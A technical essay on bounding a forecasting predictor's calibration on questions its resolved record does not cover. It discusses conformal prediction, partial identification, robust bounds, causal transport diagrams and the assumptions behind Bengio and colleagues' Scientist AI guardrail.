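For a yes-or-no question, the method returns a set of answers. A natural score is 1 minus the probability the predictor gave the true answer. In the record of 300 questions where the predictor gave "yes" a 70% probability, the 210 whose answer was yes score 0.3 and the other 90 score 0.7. Only 70% of the scores are 0.3, so 90% coverage requires a cutoff of 0.7. For a new question at 70%, "yes" would score 0.3 and "no" would score 0.7. Neither exceeds the cutoff, so the set is {yes, no}, which gives the analyst no information because it always contains the true answer.

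An infinite weight also produces {yes, no}, so the analyst cannot tell from the set whether the question is uncertain or outside the record. The analyst should therefore report p_∞ alongside the set. Smaller sets are not much help with rare harms either, because forecasts of 3% and 0.3% could both lead to {no}.

### Answering only where the record overlaps the target

Selective methods decide in advance which target questions to answer. The selective version of the feature-matching method in *KMM-CP* chooses the weights and a subset of the target cases together. It drops the target cases that are hardest to match, then recomputes the weights for the rest. The method's cutoff leaves out the share at infinity, so it depends on this selection step to handle cases outside the support.

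The researchers tested it on five datasets of drug-like molecules, using the 15% of molecules least like the others as the target. They kept half of the target molecules and measured the average gap between actual and intended coverage, for intended coverages from 50% to 90%.

| Property to predict | Ordinary conformal | Weighted, all molecules | Weighted, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 points | 7.8 | 6.5 |
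| Toxicity (several tests) | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain from the blood | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxic to the heart | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocks HIV | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The selective version had the smallest gap on every dataset, and on average its gap was 55% smaller than that of an earlier weighting method designed for drug discovery. Some of the improvement probably comes from dropping the most unusual molecules. On the third dataset, coverage was still off by 21 points among the molecules it kept, so passing the selection step does not show that the intervals are reliable.

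The researchers set the share to keep at one half for every dataset. A fixed share is risky when the analyst does not know how much of the target the record covers. On the list of 1,000 questions, keeping half would make it possible to exclude all 400 forty-year questions, but keeping 70% would mean including at least 100 of them.

Abstaining may be acceptable in drug discovery, where a laboratory can test the remaining molecules or set them aside. But a guardrail has to release or withhold an answer even when its predictor abstains. If it always withholds the answer in these cases, it may block many harmless requests merely because they are unusual. If it releases the answer, it does so without a risk estimate that the record can support.

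## Bounding calibration on questions no record covers

When a question falls outside the record, weighted conformal prediction returns an interval that contains every possible answer. An analyst can usually say more about a list of questions, because the record covers part of the list and the frequency of yes in the rest must lie between 0 and 1. This approach, which economists call partial identification, gives the range of values that fit the data and the stated assumptions when these do not determine a single value.

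### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the predictor puts every question on a new target list at 70%. The record covers 40% of the list, with the same mix of short and long horizons as the original target, so about 53% of those questions should come true. The other 60% have forty-year horizons. If u is the uncovered share, the frequency of yes on the whole list is

(1 − u) · (covered frequency) + u · (uncovered frequency).

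The record gives an estimate of the covered frequency but not of the uncovered one. Setting the uncovered frequency to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range:

0.4 × 0.53 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.21 and 0.4 × 0.53 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.81.

Between 21% and 81% of the questions will resolve yes, so the forecast of 70% could be from 49 points too high to 11 points too low. The width of this range always equals the share of questions the record doesn't cover, here 60 points. No method can narrow the range using the record alone, because the record would be the same whatever the answers to the uncovered questions.

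The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this form in 1989 for surveys in which some people do not answer. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) mentions a related proposal from 1954 by Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey. Cochran later played it down because the worst-case errors were too large to be useful.

The range still depends on assuming covariate shift, because resolved questions stand in for the covered target questions, whereas the known answers in a survey come from the population of interest itself. If the 53% could be off by five points either way, the range widens by two points at each end. Without the covariate shift assumption, the range is 0% to 100%.

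The 53% also has a sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how a different assignment of reviewers to papers would have turned out, shows how to include it. The study fills in the lowest and then the highest possible score for each outcome it cannot estimate, and puts a confidence interval around the resulting range. The margin at each end can be slightly smaller than usual because the true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide range. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 84%. More resolved questions of the same kinds would remove the extra three points at each end but not the 60 points between them.

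### When the uncovered share is small

Worst-case bounds can be conclusive when few of the target questions are uncovered. With a covered frequency of 53%, the top of the range is below 70% whenever the uncovered share is under 36%. A forecast of 70% would then be too high for the list as a whole, however the uncovered questions turned out. The earlier list of 1,000 questions has an uncovered share of 40% and a covered frequency of 55%, so its range is 33% to 73%, which narrowly fails to rule out 70%.

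Rare harms require much better coverage. Suppose the predictor says 3% and is exactly right on the covered questions. To show that the frequency on the whole list is below 5%, the analyst can leave at most about 2% of the questions uncovered.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use a similar split to estimate the average effect of a medical treatment. They estimate outcomes where the data contain enough comparable patients and allow any outcome elsewhere. One of their datasets has 5,735 hospital patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. Some kinds of patient almost always or almost never had the procedure, which made some weights so large that the usual 95% interval covered every possible effect. The new method's interval ran from a 3 to a 10 percentage point reduction in 30-day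 survival. The method worked because very few patients lacked good counterparts.

Their method also gives a way to choose the minimum e(x) in the overlap check. Raising the minimum leaves more of the target uncovered but makes the estimate for the covered part steadier, so Susmann and colleagues try many minimums and use the narrowest interval, with slightly larger margins to allow for the search. In the earlier case, three resolved questions stood in for 40% of the target. Sampling error in those three answers alone adds very roughly 45 points to the width of the interval, whereas treating that part of the target as uncovered adds 40. With ten such questions, sampling error would add about 25 points, so it would be better to keep them.

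### What narrows the range

Suppose the analyst assumes that between 30% and 70% of the forty-year questions will resolve yes. The share of the whole list that resolves yes is then between 39% and 63%, so the forecast of 70% is too high by 7 to 31 points.

| Assumed frequency among uncovered questions | Frequency on the whole list | Error of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 21% to 81% | 11 points too low to 49 too high |
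| 30% to 70% | 39% to 63% | 7 to 31 points too high |
| 60% to 90% | 57% to 75% | 5 points too low to 13 too high |
| 53%, as among covered questions | 53% | 17 points too high |

Every row includes the same 21 points from the record, and the assumption determines the rest. Two analysts with the same record could therefore disagree about whether the predictor is overconfident. An analyst who lets software rescale the weights, as in the earlier example, is in effect choosing the last row and assuming that answers are missing at random. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible unless someone randomised which answers are missing. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

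A common assumption is that forecasts do not become more accurate as their horizon lengthens. A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no, so if a fraction y of such forecasts come true, their Brier score is 0.49 − 0.40y. The score is 0.17 for the short-horizon questions in the record and 0.29 for the long-horizon ones. If the forty-year forecasts score 0.29 or worse, at most 50% of them come true. The frequency on the list is then between 21% and 51%, and the 70% forecast is at least 19 points too high.

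The rise from 0.17 to 0.29 gives this assumption some support, and older forecasts whose deadlines have passed could add more. But some questions get easier as the deadline gets later. For example, an event with a steady 10% yearly risk is hard to predict over five years but almost certain to happen within forty. The assumption must also hold at the 70% level. A predictor could become less accurate overall while giving 70% forecasts only on the forty-year questions it understands best.

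An analyst could instead assume a limit on how much the frequency changes between similar questions. Suppose the short horizons are about six weeks and the long ones about a year, which is three doublings. The frequency falls by 30 points, or ten points per doubling. Forty years is another 5.3 doublings. If the frequency changes by at most five points per doubling after the first year, between 23% and 77% of the forty-year questions come true, and the range for the list is 35% to 67%. If it can keep changing by ten points per doubling, the forty-year frequency could be anything, and the assumption does not narrow the range. An analyst can use the record to show that a limit is too strict for horizons up to a year, but not that any limit holds beyond that.

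A third option is to assume a limit on how much the chance of a yes differs between covered and uncovered questions. If the odds of a yes among uncovered questions are between half and double the odds among covered ones, the uncovered frequency is between 36% and 69%, and the frequency for the whole list is between 43% and 63%. The analyst can support such a limit by measuring how much the odds differ between pools that both have answers, such as two platforms or two decades. This is convincing only if those pools differ from each other about as much as the uncovered questions differ from the covered ones. For forty-year questions, the analyst would probably also need an argument about causes.

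An analyst can also combine assumptions. In an example from Manski, the survival probability lies between 40% and 70% for one clinician's patients, between 20% and 60% for a second's, and between 50% and 100% for a third's. If the true probability is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. In the forecasting example, an analyst who accepts both the 30% to 70% range and the assumption about accuracy can conclude that 30% to 50% of the forty-year questions come true, which gives 39% to 51% for the list. If two ranges do not overlap, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, at least one of the assumptions is false.

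### Distributionally robust bounds

Distributionally robust methods consider every target distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the record and report the worst result among them. This sounds like protection against unfamiliar questions, but whether it is depends on how the analyst measures distance. Two popular measures are the chi-squared divergence, which is the χ² used earlier to show the cost of thin overlap, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

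KL = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x)).

Both divergences divide by p(x), so both are infinite if the target contains any kind of question that the record cannot contain. A set with a finite radius, however large, therefore includes no distribution that gives such questions any probability. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general rule that this happens whenever the penalty grows faster than linearly in the density ratio.

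In the 300-question example, the original target has a KL divergence of 0.70 from the record, and the list with forty-year questions has an infinite divergence. If the analyst assumes covariate shift and considers every mix of questions within some KL radius of the record, each mix contains only short- and long-horizon questions. The worst-case frequency therefore stays between 50% and 80%, however large the radius. An analyst who reported 50% to 80% as a robust bound would miss half of the range from 21% to 81%. Letting the answers vary as well as the mix can widen the bound, but the set still contains no forty-year questions.

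The same difficulty arises with features measured on a continuous scale. A finite record contains only finitely many values, so a KL set centred on it excludes every continuous distribution, including the one that produced the data (*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, 2015).

Some other divergences, such as total variation, allow new support. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the new list is 0.63 away from the record. If the analyst allows any change of that size in the questions and their answers, the frequency could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. This range is wider than the worst-case range because the calculation doesn't use the record's coverage of 40% of the list. Total variation also treats a two-year question and a forty-year question as equally far from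 a one-year question.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for closeness by multiplying the probability that moves by how far it moves. Sets based on it can include new kinds of question, as can sets based on a reversed form of KL. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that the Wasserstein sets gave more realistic worst cases in a numerical test.

The bound depends on how someone chooses to measure the distance between questions. Measured in doublings of the horizon, the new list is 5.1 doublings from the record. If the chance of a yes changes by at most ten percentage points per doubling, the frequency of yes answers on the list differs from the record's 70% by at most 51 points, so it lies between 19% and 100%. Measured in years, the list is about 24 years from the record, and the record's rate of change is 34 points per year, so the bound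 allows any frequency.

The analyst also has to choose the radius, and can calculate it for a known list, as here, but has to guess it for questions that nobody has asked yet. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) cites results showing that, with enough data, a Wasserstein set is very likely to contain the distribution that generated the data. The radius this requires accounts for sampling error, so it shrinks as the record grows. It will eventually be too small to include the forty-year questions, because their distance from the record does not shrink.

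### Comparing predictors when answers are missing

An analyst who cannot tell how good a predictor is may still be able to show that another one is better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study decisions that determine which answers anyone sees. A court learns whether a defendant misbehaves on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. If judges and lenders use information that the data do not include, any assignment of answers to the missing cases is consistent with the data.

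Liu and colleagues compare an existing yes/no algorithm with possible replacements. They fill in each missing answer so that the existing algorithm is right, which is the hardest case for any replacement. If a replacement still makes fewer errors for each of two groups, and treats the groups at least as equally as the existing algorithm does, the same is true whatever the missing answers are. They also show how to construct such a replacement when one exists.

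Their theorem excludes kinds of case with no observed answers, so it does not cover forty-year questions, but a simpler version of the idea does. Suppose the analyst corrects the forecasts for covered questions to 80% for short horizons and 50% for long ones, and leaves the forty-year forecasts at 70%. Under covariate shift, the correction lowers the expected Brier score on the covered part by 0.037 and leaves the score on the uncovered part unchanged, whatever the answers are. The expected score on the whole list improves by about 0.015, so the analyst can recommend the correction without knowing whether the corrected predictor is calibrated on the list.

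### Using a judge who makes mistakes

Hanada and Futami (2026) prove in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that the verdicts of one judge with unknown error rates do not in general determine the calibration error, no matter how many verdicts there are. This limit applies when the verdicts of such a judge, whether an expert or a language model, replace the missing answers to disputed and unobservable questions.

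In one example, a predictor's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the predictor gives a probability of z, the judge says yes with probability 0.35 + 0.30z. At least two explanations fit these verdicts exactly.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes when the truth is no | 20% | 10% |
| Judge says yes when the truth is yes | 80% | 90% |
| True frequency when the predictor says z | 0.25 + 0.50z | 0.3125 + 0.375z |
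| Calibration error (ECE) | 12.5% | 15.6% |

In explanation B, the judge makes fewer mistakes and the predictor is worse calibrated. Asking the same judge about more questions would not help tell the explanations apart.

Using more judges can help, because the pattern of agreement among three judges determines each one's error rates. Two judges are enough if the share of true statements differs between questions with high and low forecasts. Both results require that the judges do better than chance, that their mistakes are independent given whether the statement is true, and that their error rates do not depend on the predictor's forecast. Language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, which would violate the independence assumption.

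Ignoring the judges' errors can make a predictor's calibration worse. In an experiment on census income data, Hanada and Futami simulated judges with various error rates. Adjusting the forecasts to match the judges' average verdicts raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.6% to 9.2%, while a correction that accounted for the estimated error rates lowered it to 0.8%.

An analyst with only one judge can still get a range by putting upper limits on the judge's error rates. Suppose the uncovered 60% of the list were statements about users' intentions instead of events forty years away, and the judge called 44% of them true. If the judge is wrong on at most 20% of true statements and at most 20% of false ones, between 30% and 55% of these statements are true. The range for the whole list is then 39% to 54%. For questions about events forty years away, though, nobody can check whether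 the judge does better than chance.

### Reporting the range and the point where the decision changes

A range alone leaves out useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) notes that two datasets can give the same bounds for a whole population even when only one shows a clear effect in part of it, and recommends reporting both the bounds and the estimate for that part. In the forecasting example, the analyst should report that about 53% of the covered questions are expected to come true, that the covered questions make up 40% of the list, and that the range for the whole list is 21% to 81%. The analyst should also state the assumption behind any narrower range.

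It also helps to work out how strong an assumption the decision requires. If a decision changes when the frequency on the list reaches some value t, the uncovered frequency at which it changes is

(t − (1 − u) · covered frequency) / u.

For the predictor to be calibrated on the list as a whole, t must be 70%, so 81% of the forty-year questions would have to come true. If the user can tolerate an error of ten points either way, that share has to be between 65% and 98%. The user can then ask whether there is any reason to expect so many of them to come true, when only half of the long-horizon questions in the record did.

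Sometimes a person has to choose a number before anyone can settle this. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option that falls least short of the best possible choice in the worst case. If the penalty for an error is its square, this rule selects the midpoint of the range, 51%, as the single forecast for the list. Its Brier score is at most 0.09 worse than the best single forecast's, whereas keeping 70% could make the score 0.24 worse. The midpoint is the right choice only if overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, which is unlikely for a guardrail.

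Suppose a guardrail's designers will release a class of answers if at most 2% of them lead to harm. The predicted probability of harm is 1%, which is correct for the covered requests, and 10% of requests are uncovered. If every answer to an uncovered request leads to harm, 10.9% of all the answers do. The designers' limit holds as long as at most 11% of the answers to uncovered requests lead to harm. If the designers cannot give a good reason to expect that, they could withhold those answers and release the rest.

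## Stating the causal assumptions that would justify the transfer

The designers would usually need a causal argument to justify expecting that few answers to uncovered requests lead to harm. They might argue, for example, that these requests are unusual only in their wording, and that wording doesn't affect how much damage an answer does. Assuming covariate shift also requires a causal argument, although analysts often don't give one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They propose diagrams that make the assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

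### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The variables with arrows into a node, together with random noise, determine its value through a rule called its mechanism. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect.

The diagram also shows which variables are independent once the analyst holds others fixed. Two variables are independent when every path between them is blocked. If age affects income and income affects diet, holding income fixed blocks that path between age and diet. Holding a common cause fixed likewise blocks the path through it. A common effect, however, blocks the path through it until the analyst holds it, or something it affects, fixed. For instance, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails and that the first was heads, the second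 must be tails.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram adds a node, S, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A variable without such an arrow works the same way in both. If S points to every variable, the populations may have nothing in common, and no result can transfer.

Transport is justified when the measured features block every path from S to the outcome. Covariate shift then holds, and the analyst only has to take the probability of the outcome given those features and average it over the features' distribution in the target.

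Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger people and 30% of older people, and that 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger but only 40% in New York. If S points only to age, the transport formula is

P_NY(cure | treated) = Σ P_LA(cure | treated, age) · P_NY(age) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 42%,

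compared with 51% in Los Angeles. "Treated" here means that the experimenter assigned the treatment, so people's own choices play no part.

This is the same calculation as reweighting, but the diagram also shows when reweighting is wrong. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills are correlated with age but do not affect the cure. If New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn languages earlier, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the right answer for New York is the unadjusted 51%, and reweighting by skill would introduce error. If skills differ because the cities' age mixes differ, 51% is wrong. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know why the skills differ.

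The number of public forecasters on a question could mislead an analyst in the same way. It may correlate with the amount of evidence in the record, but a company's internal questions have no public forecasters, however much evidence there is.

*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) requires a justification for leaving any arrow out of a selection diagram. Under its method, the diagram includes every arrow that exists in either population, every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations, and every path from S to the outcome that timing or expert knowledge cannot rule out.

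### When the answer affects what enters the record

Selection diagrams describe differences between two populations, but a record can also be an unrepresentative sample of a single population. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when an analyst can correct for that. The paper adds a node for inclusion in the data, called R here, and proves that the selected data alone determine P(Y = 1 | x) if and only if the diagram makes R independent of Y given x.

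The proof that correction is impossible when the outcome drives inclusion uses two worlds with the same record. In one world, half of all questions resolve yes, and the record includes 60% of the yeses but only 20% of the noes, so the record is 75% yes. In the other, 75% of questions resolve yes and the answer doesn't affect inclusion, so the record is again 75% yes. No amount of data from the record can distinguish the two worlds. Early resolution is one way for the answer to affect inclusion.

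If inclusion depends only on the answer, it multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor for every kind of question (three in the first world), so ratios of odds remain correct. If the record of 300 questions had this flaw, an analyst could still conclude that the odds of a yes were four times as high for short horizons as for long ones. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) works out more generally when the odds ratio can be recovered. Calibration, however, depends on the frequencies themselves, which the odds ratio does not determine.

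One extra number would be enough to correct the frequencies. Suppose a random audit of all the questions forecast at 70%, including those missing from the record, found that 50% came true. The corrected frequencies would be 63% for short horizons and 30% for long ones, instead of 80% and 50%.

Another remedy is to measure whatever links the answer to inclusion. Suppose people resolve overdue questions mainly when the news covers them, and the news mostly covers events that happened. The analyst looks up coverage for every overdue question, resolved or not, and finds it for 40% of them. Among resolved questions, 90% of those with coverage came true and 10% of those without. If resolution depends on the answer only through coverage, the overall frequency is

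0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%.

If 90% of the questions with coverage had resolved but only 15% of the others, the uncorrected record would show 74%.

Without extra data, the analyst needs stronger assumptions. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that in one model of women's labour supply, researchers cannot correct the selection bias without assuming a particular functional form. The economist James Heckman's correction, for example, assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise.

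### A diagram for forecasting questions

The following table describes a possible diagram for forecasting questions. The diagram separates the quality of the evidence from its content, because only the content depends on what will happen.

| Variable | Meaning | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of the question | Nothing else in the diagram |
| Horizon | Time until the due date | Topic |
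| World mechanism | The process that could bring the event about, which nobody observes directly | Topic |
| Evidence quality | How much data there is and how reliable it is | Topic, horizon |
| Evidence content | Whether the data point to yes or no | Evidence quality, world mechanism |
| Forecast | The stated probability | Topic, horizon, evidence quality and content |
| Outcome | Yes or no | Topic, horizon, world mechanism |
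| Resolution | Whether the answer is known | Topic, horizon, and the outcome if the record has a bias from early resolution |

Assume that the analyst has removed that bias, so there is no arrow from outcome to resolution. For calibration, the analyst also holds the forecast fixed, so the measured features and the forecast together must block every path from S to the outcome. The frequency of yes among target questions put at v is then

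Σ q(x | v) · P(Y = 1 | x, v),

where q(x | v) is the share of those questions with features x.

**Only the mix of topics differs.** S points only to topic. Holding topic fixed blocks every path from S to the outcome, so calibration within each topic carries over and the formula works.

A different mix of horizons may not be as harmless as it looks. If question writers set short deadlines for events that seem imminent, a one-year deadline in the record suggests that the event is close. It doesn't suggest this when a regulator asks about every chemical with the same one-year deadline. In the diagram, imminence is a hidden cause of both horizon and outcome, and holding the horizon fixed opens a path from S through imminence to the outcome.

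**Evidence quality differs, and the analyst has measured it.** Suppose the predictor says 70% whenever the data point to yes, without allowing for how reliable they are. Such forecasts come true 90% of the time with strong evidence and 60% with weak evidence. If a third of the record has strong evidence, 70% of these forecasts come true and the predictor looks calibrated. If only 10% of the target questions have strong evidence, the formula gives

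0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%.

This correction is impossible if the analyst has not recorded evidence quality. In that case, holding the forecast fixed opens a path from S through the evidence to the world mechanism, because the forecast is a common effect of evidence quality and what will actually happen. The share of questions on a topic whose answer is yes could be the same in both pools, and the 70% forecasts would still come true less often in the target.

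**The mechanism behind the outcome or the forecast differs.** If S points directly to the outcome, no feature can block the path, as when a new law changes how often chemicals cause harm and the analyst has no feature for it. If S points to the hidden world mechanism, holding topic and horizon fixed does not block the path either.

The transfer also fails if there is an arrow from S to the forecast, even if the world works the same way in both pools. For example, if a predictor uses the cues in questions written by working backwards from the news, its forecasts in the record carry information that its target forecasts lack, so a 70% forecast means something different in each pool.

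The diagram is only as reliable as the knowledge used to draw it, and someone else might add more arrows. The disagreement would then at least be about something specific, such as whether deadlines depend on imminence, and people who write questions could give evidence about that.

### Why the formula still needs overlap

A diagram may imply that P(Y = 1 | x, v) is the same in both pools, but it cannot provide an estimate of that probability for kinds of question missing from the record.

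Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, use data from a trial that compared two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and one inviting people to a walk-in clinic. To create a gap in coverage, they kept only the 1,016 men. Within six weeks, 53% of those offered a kit had taken a test, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in. They wanted to know how much the kits would raise testing at another clinic, represented by 1,000 simulated patients, 57% of whom were women.

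They consider restricting the conclusion to men, which would leave the clinic without advice for most of its patients. Ignoring gender would give an answer for everyone, but it assumes that the kits work as well for women as for men. They prefer to estimate the effect for men from the trial and to model the effect for women using outside knowledge, such as other studies or a panel of experts. The data cannot determine this model's parameters, so the analyst specifies a range of plausible values, draws from it thousands of times and reports the spread of results.

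The effect among men is 32 percentage points. If we ignore age and allow any effect among women, the effect at the clinic could range from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 71 points. If outside studies suggested a rise of 10 to 40 points among women, the range would narrow to a rise of 19 to 37 points.

Zivich and colleagues argue that this requires weaker assumptions than leaving gender out, because leaving gender out is the special case in which the outside model adds exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The original trial did include women, so they could check the results. The combined approach gave accurate answers when the outside model was well chosen, and neither kind of restriction answered the original question. In *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023), the uncovered region is a range of values on a continuous scale, which is closer to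 the problem of long horizons.

For the regulator's chemical, the outside model could be a formula for how risk builds up over time. If chemicals of this kind cause serious harm in 0.1% of cases within a year, and the yearly risk stays constant, they will cause it in about 3.9% of cases within forty years. The formula takes the place of the missing forty-year questions. But if the harm comes from slow accumulation in the body, there might be no cases in the first year.

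### The accuracy assumptions of Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues base their argument for their predictor's accuracy on how it is trained, rather than on a track record. They start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible causal model of the world, and update it on a fixed dataset. Training is meant to bring the predictor's answers close to the resulting Bayesian posterior. They assume that at least one model under consideration is correct, and that a growing dataset eventually provides all the information about the model that observations can.

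Requirement 3.32 comes closest to a selection diagram. Every future variable must have a past counterpart with exactly the same causal mechanism. In a diagram comparing the past with the future, S would then have no arrows into mechanisms, which rules out a change in how the world produces outcomes. Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by noting that the laws of physics do not change over time.

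The requirement is plausible for basic laws, but it does not provide overlap. The body may process a chemical the same way in year forty as in year one, even if there are no data on its effects after forty years of exposure. The matching past variable also need not have a known answer, because the past is defined to include unobserved causes of the data. The requirement concerns mechanisms in the world, so the predictor could still make larger errors on target questions.

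Under Assumption 4.13, the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will actually ask it, meaning that as training continues, the share of these questions on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. Bengio and colleagues thus assume accuracy relative to the posterior on the target distribution q(x) rather than deriving it from performance on p(x).

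From this they prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare. In any such case the answer and the posterior differ by more than five points, and the assumption already makes differences that large rare. But they acknowledge that the result is an average over questions. If one request in 10,000 concerns a deadly toxin, the predictor could be wrong on all of them and the share of bad answers would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

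Proposition 4.16 gives a stronger guarantee, but for fewer statements. With enough data and computation, the predictor's classification of statements as true, false or unknown approaches that of the ideal posterior, if the statements are observable and the observed data settle whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues write that these guarantees "do not apply to most statements", because most remain uncertain. They don't apply to the forty-year chemical question for the same reason.

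For uncertain statements, the guarantee is about the posterior itself. If the predictor outputs 7% and is within two percentage points of the posterior, then the posterior is below 10%. A guardrail could use this guarantee to apply a threshold, as long as someone can bound the predictor's error.

### Closeness to the posterior is not calibration

The predictor's error about the world has two parts: its distance from the posterior and the posterior's distance from the truth. More computation can reduce the first. The second depends on the data, the prior and the models considered. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken.

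The discussion of overlap described two moderate worlds with the same record. In the first, 70% of the uncovered questions resolve yes, and in the second, 30% do. If the prior gives the worlds equal odds and treats the questions alike, the posterior for each question is 50%. A predictor that matches this posterior exactly is 20 points too low in the first world and 20 points too high in the second.

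A posterior is calibrated on average over the worlds the prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities. In this example, half of the questions assigned 50% come true if we average over both worlds. But the target questions all come from one world, and a mistake about that world can skew the probabilities for thousands of them in the same direction.

Resolved questions can show that a predictor is miscalibrated on them, but not whether it approximated the posterior badly or the posterior itself was wrong. The first fault requires more training, and the second requires better data or a better prior.

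### Their reply to the worry about unfamiliar subjects

Bengio and colleagues consider a related objection. Most of their training data outside mathematics and formal science would be records of what people said, such as "a company claimed that this chemical is safe". The predictor has to answer a different kind of question, such as whether the chemical is safe, and it might do this poorly on subjects where it has rarely seen a plain statement of fact.

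They reply first that the training method requires the predictor to account for whether each claim is true, as a possible hidden cause of the source making it. The predictor is therefore trained on factual statements even on subjects where the data contain only people's claims. Language is also compositional, in that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, so a predictor that can interpret "chemical", "harm" and "forty years" should be able to interpret new combinations of them.

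They also expect "semantic anchoring", meaning that a factual statement has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with what it implies or contradicts, and with measurements and reports from many sources. A predictor that gave the statement a different meaning would explain this material less well. They say the system should express uncertainty or abstain where the anchoring is weak.

This reasonably addresses the worry that the predictor will misinterpret the question, but it does less to show that the probability is right. A predictor could interpret the forty-year question correctly, answer 3% in every language, and still be wrong because nobody has data on slow harms. Abstention would help only if the system detected that it had little evidence.

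### Which assumptions can be tested

Bengio and colleagues present their assumptions about meaning as premises to test in any real system. They suggest asking pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim, checking that answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, and looking for contradictions. They also suggest testing the system on factual questions about subjects where the training data mostly contained claims. Many of these tests can use the target questions themselves, since comparing two answers for consistency does not require knowing the true answer.

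| Assumption | A test that could refute it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor understands the question | Paraphrases, translations and contradictions | Whether a consistent answer is correct |
| It is close to the posterior on target questions | Checks that its probabilities obey the rules of probability; comparison with exact answers on small artificial problems | Closeness on real questions, where nobody can compute the posterior |
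| Mechanisms stay the same over time | Comparing calibration across past periods | Changes that begin after the record ends |
| A correct model is among those considered | Persistent errors on resolved questions that more data and training do not reduce | Errors that appear only on uncovered questions |
| Resolution does not depend on the answer, given the features | Paying to resolve a random sample of open questions | Questions that nobody can resolve at any price |

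Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence than failing one. A predictor that gives a 60% chance to an event and a 50% chance to its opposite cannot match any posterior, but one whose probabilities always add up correctly might match either the intended posterior or one that follows from a quite different prior.

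## Extrapolating accuracy and calibration to longer horizons

A predictor can pass every consistency test and still get steadily worse as the horizon lengthens. An analyst can measure this decline on resolved questions and extend the trend to longer horizons. This gives an estimate of performance even on forty-year questions, none of which have resolved, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend.

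### Measuring skill at several horizons

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across horizons, because events become more or less common as the deadline moves. The usual remedy is to compare the predictor with a naive forecast, such as the base rate for that horizon:

skill = 1 − (predictor's Brier score) / (naive forecast's Brier score).

Skill is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one that matches the naive forecast, and negative for one that does worse. The procedure has four steps.

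1. Take questions that are past their due dates and score the predictor on each at several lead times, such as one, two and five years before the due date. Leave out any question that lacks a forecast at one of these times, so that the set of questions stays the same.
2. At each lead time, compute the skill and the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of yes.
3. Fit several curves of different shapes to the results.
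4. Extend all of the curves to the target horizon and report the full range, with an allowance for sampling error.

For a language model, the earliest lead time must also come after the end of its training data.

### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose a predictor's skill falls from 0.40 at one year to 0.25 at five years, a factor of 1.6. On an exponential curve, skill shrinks by that factor every four years, so it does so five more times by year 25 and ends at about 0.02. On a power-law curve, skill shrinks by that factor each time the horizon becomes five times as long, so it does so only once more by year 25 and ends at about 0.16. On a logarithmic curve, skill falls by an equal amount each time the horizon doubles.

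| Curve | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Logarithmic | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Power law | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All three curves pass exactly through both measured points, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one. More data at three years would hardly help, because telling the exponential from the power law at that horizon would take roughly 5,000 questions, assuming half resolve yes. At ten years about 500 questions would be enough, but few records have that many.

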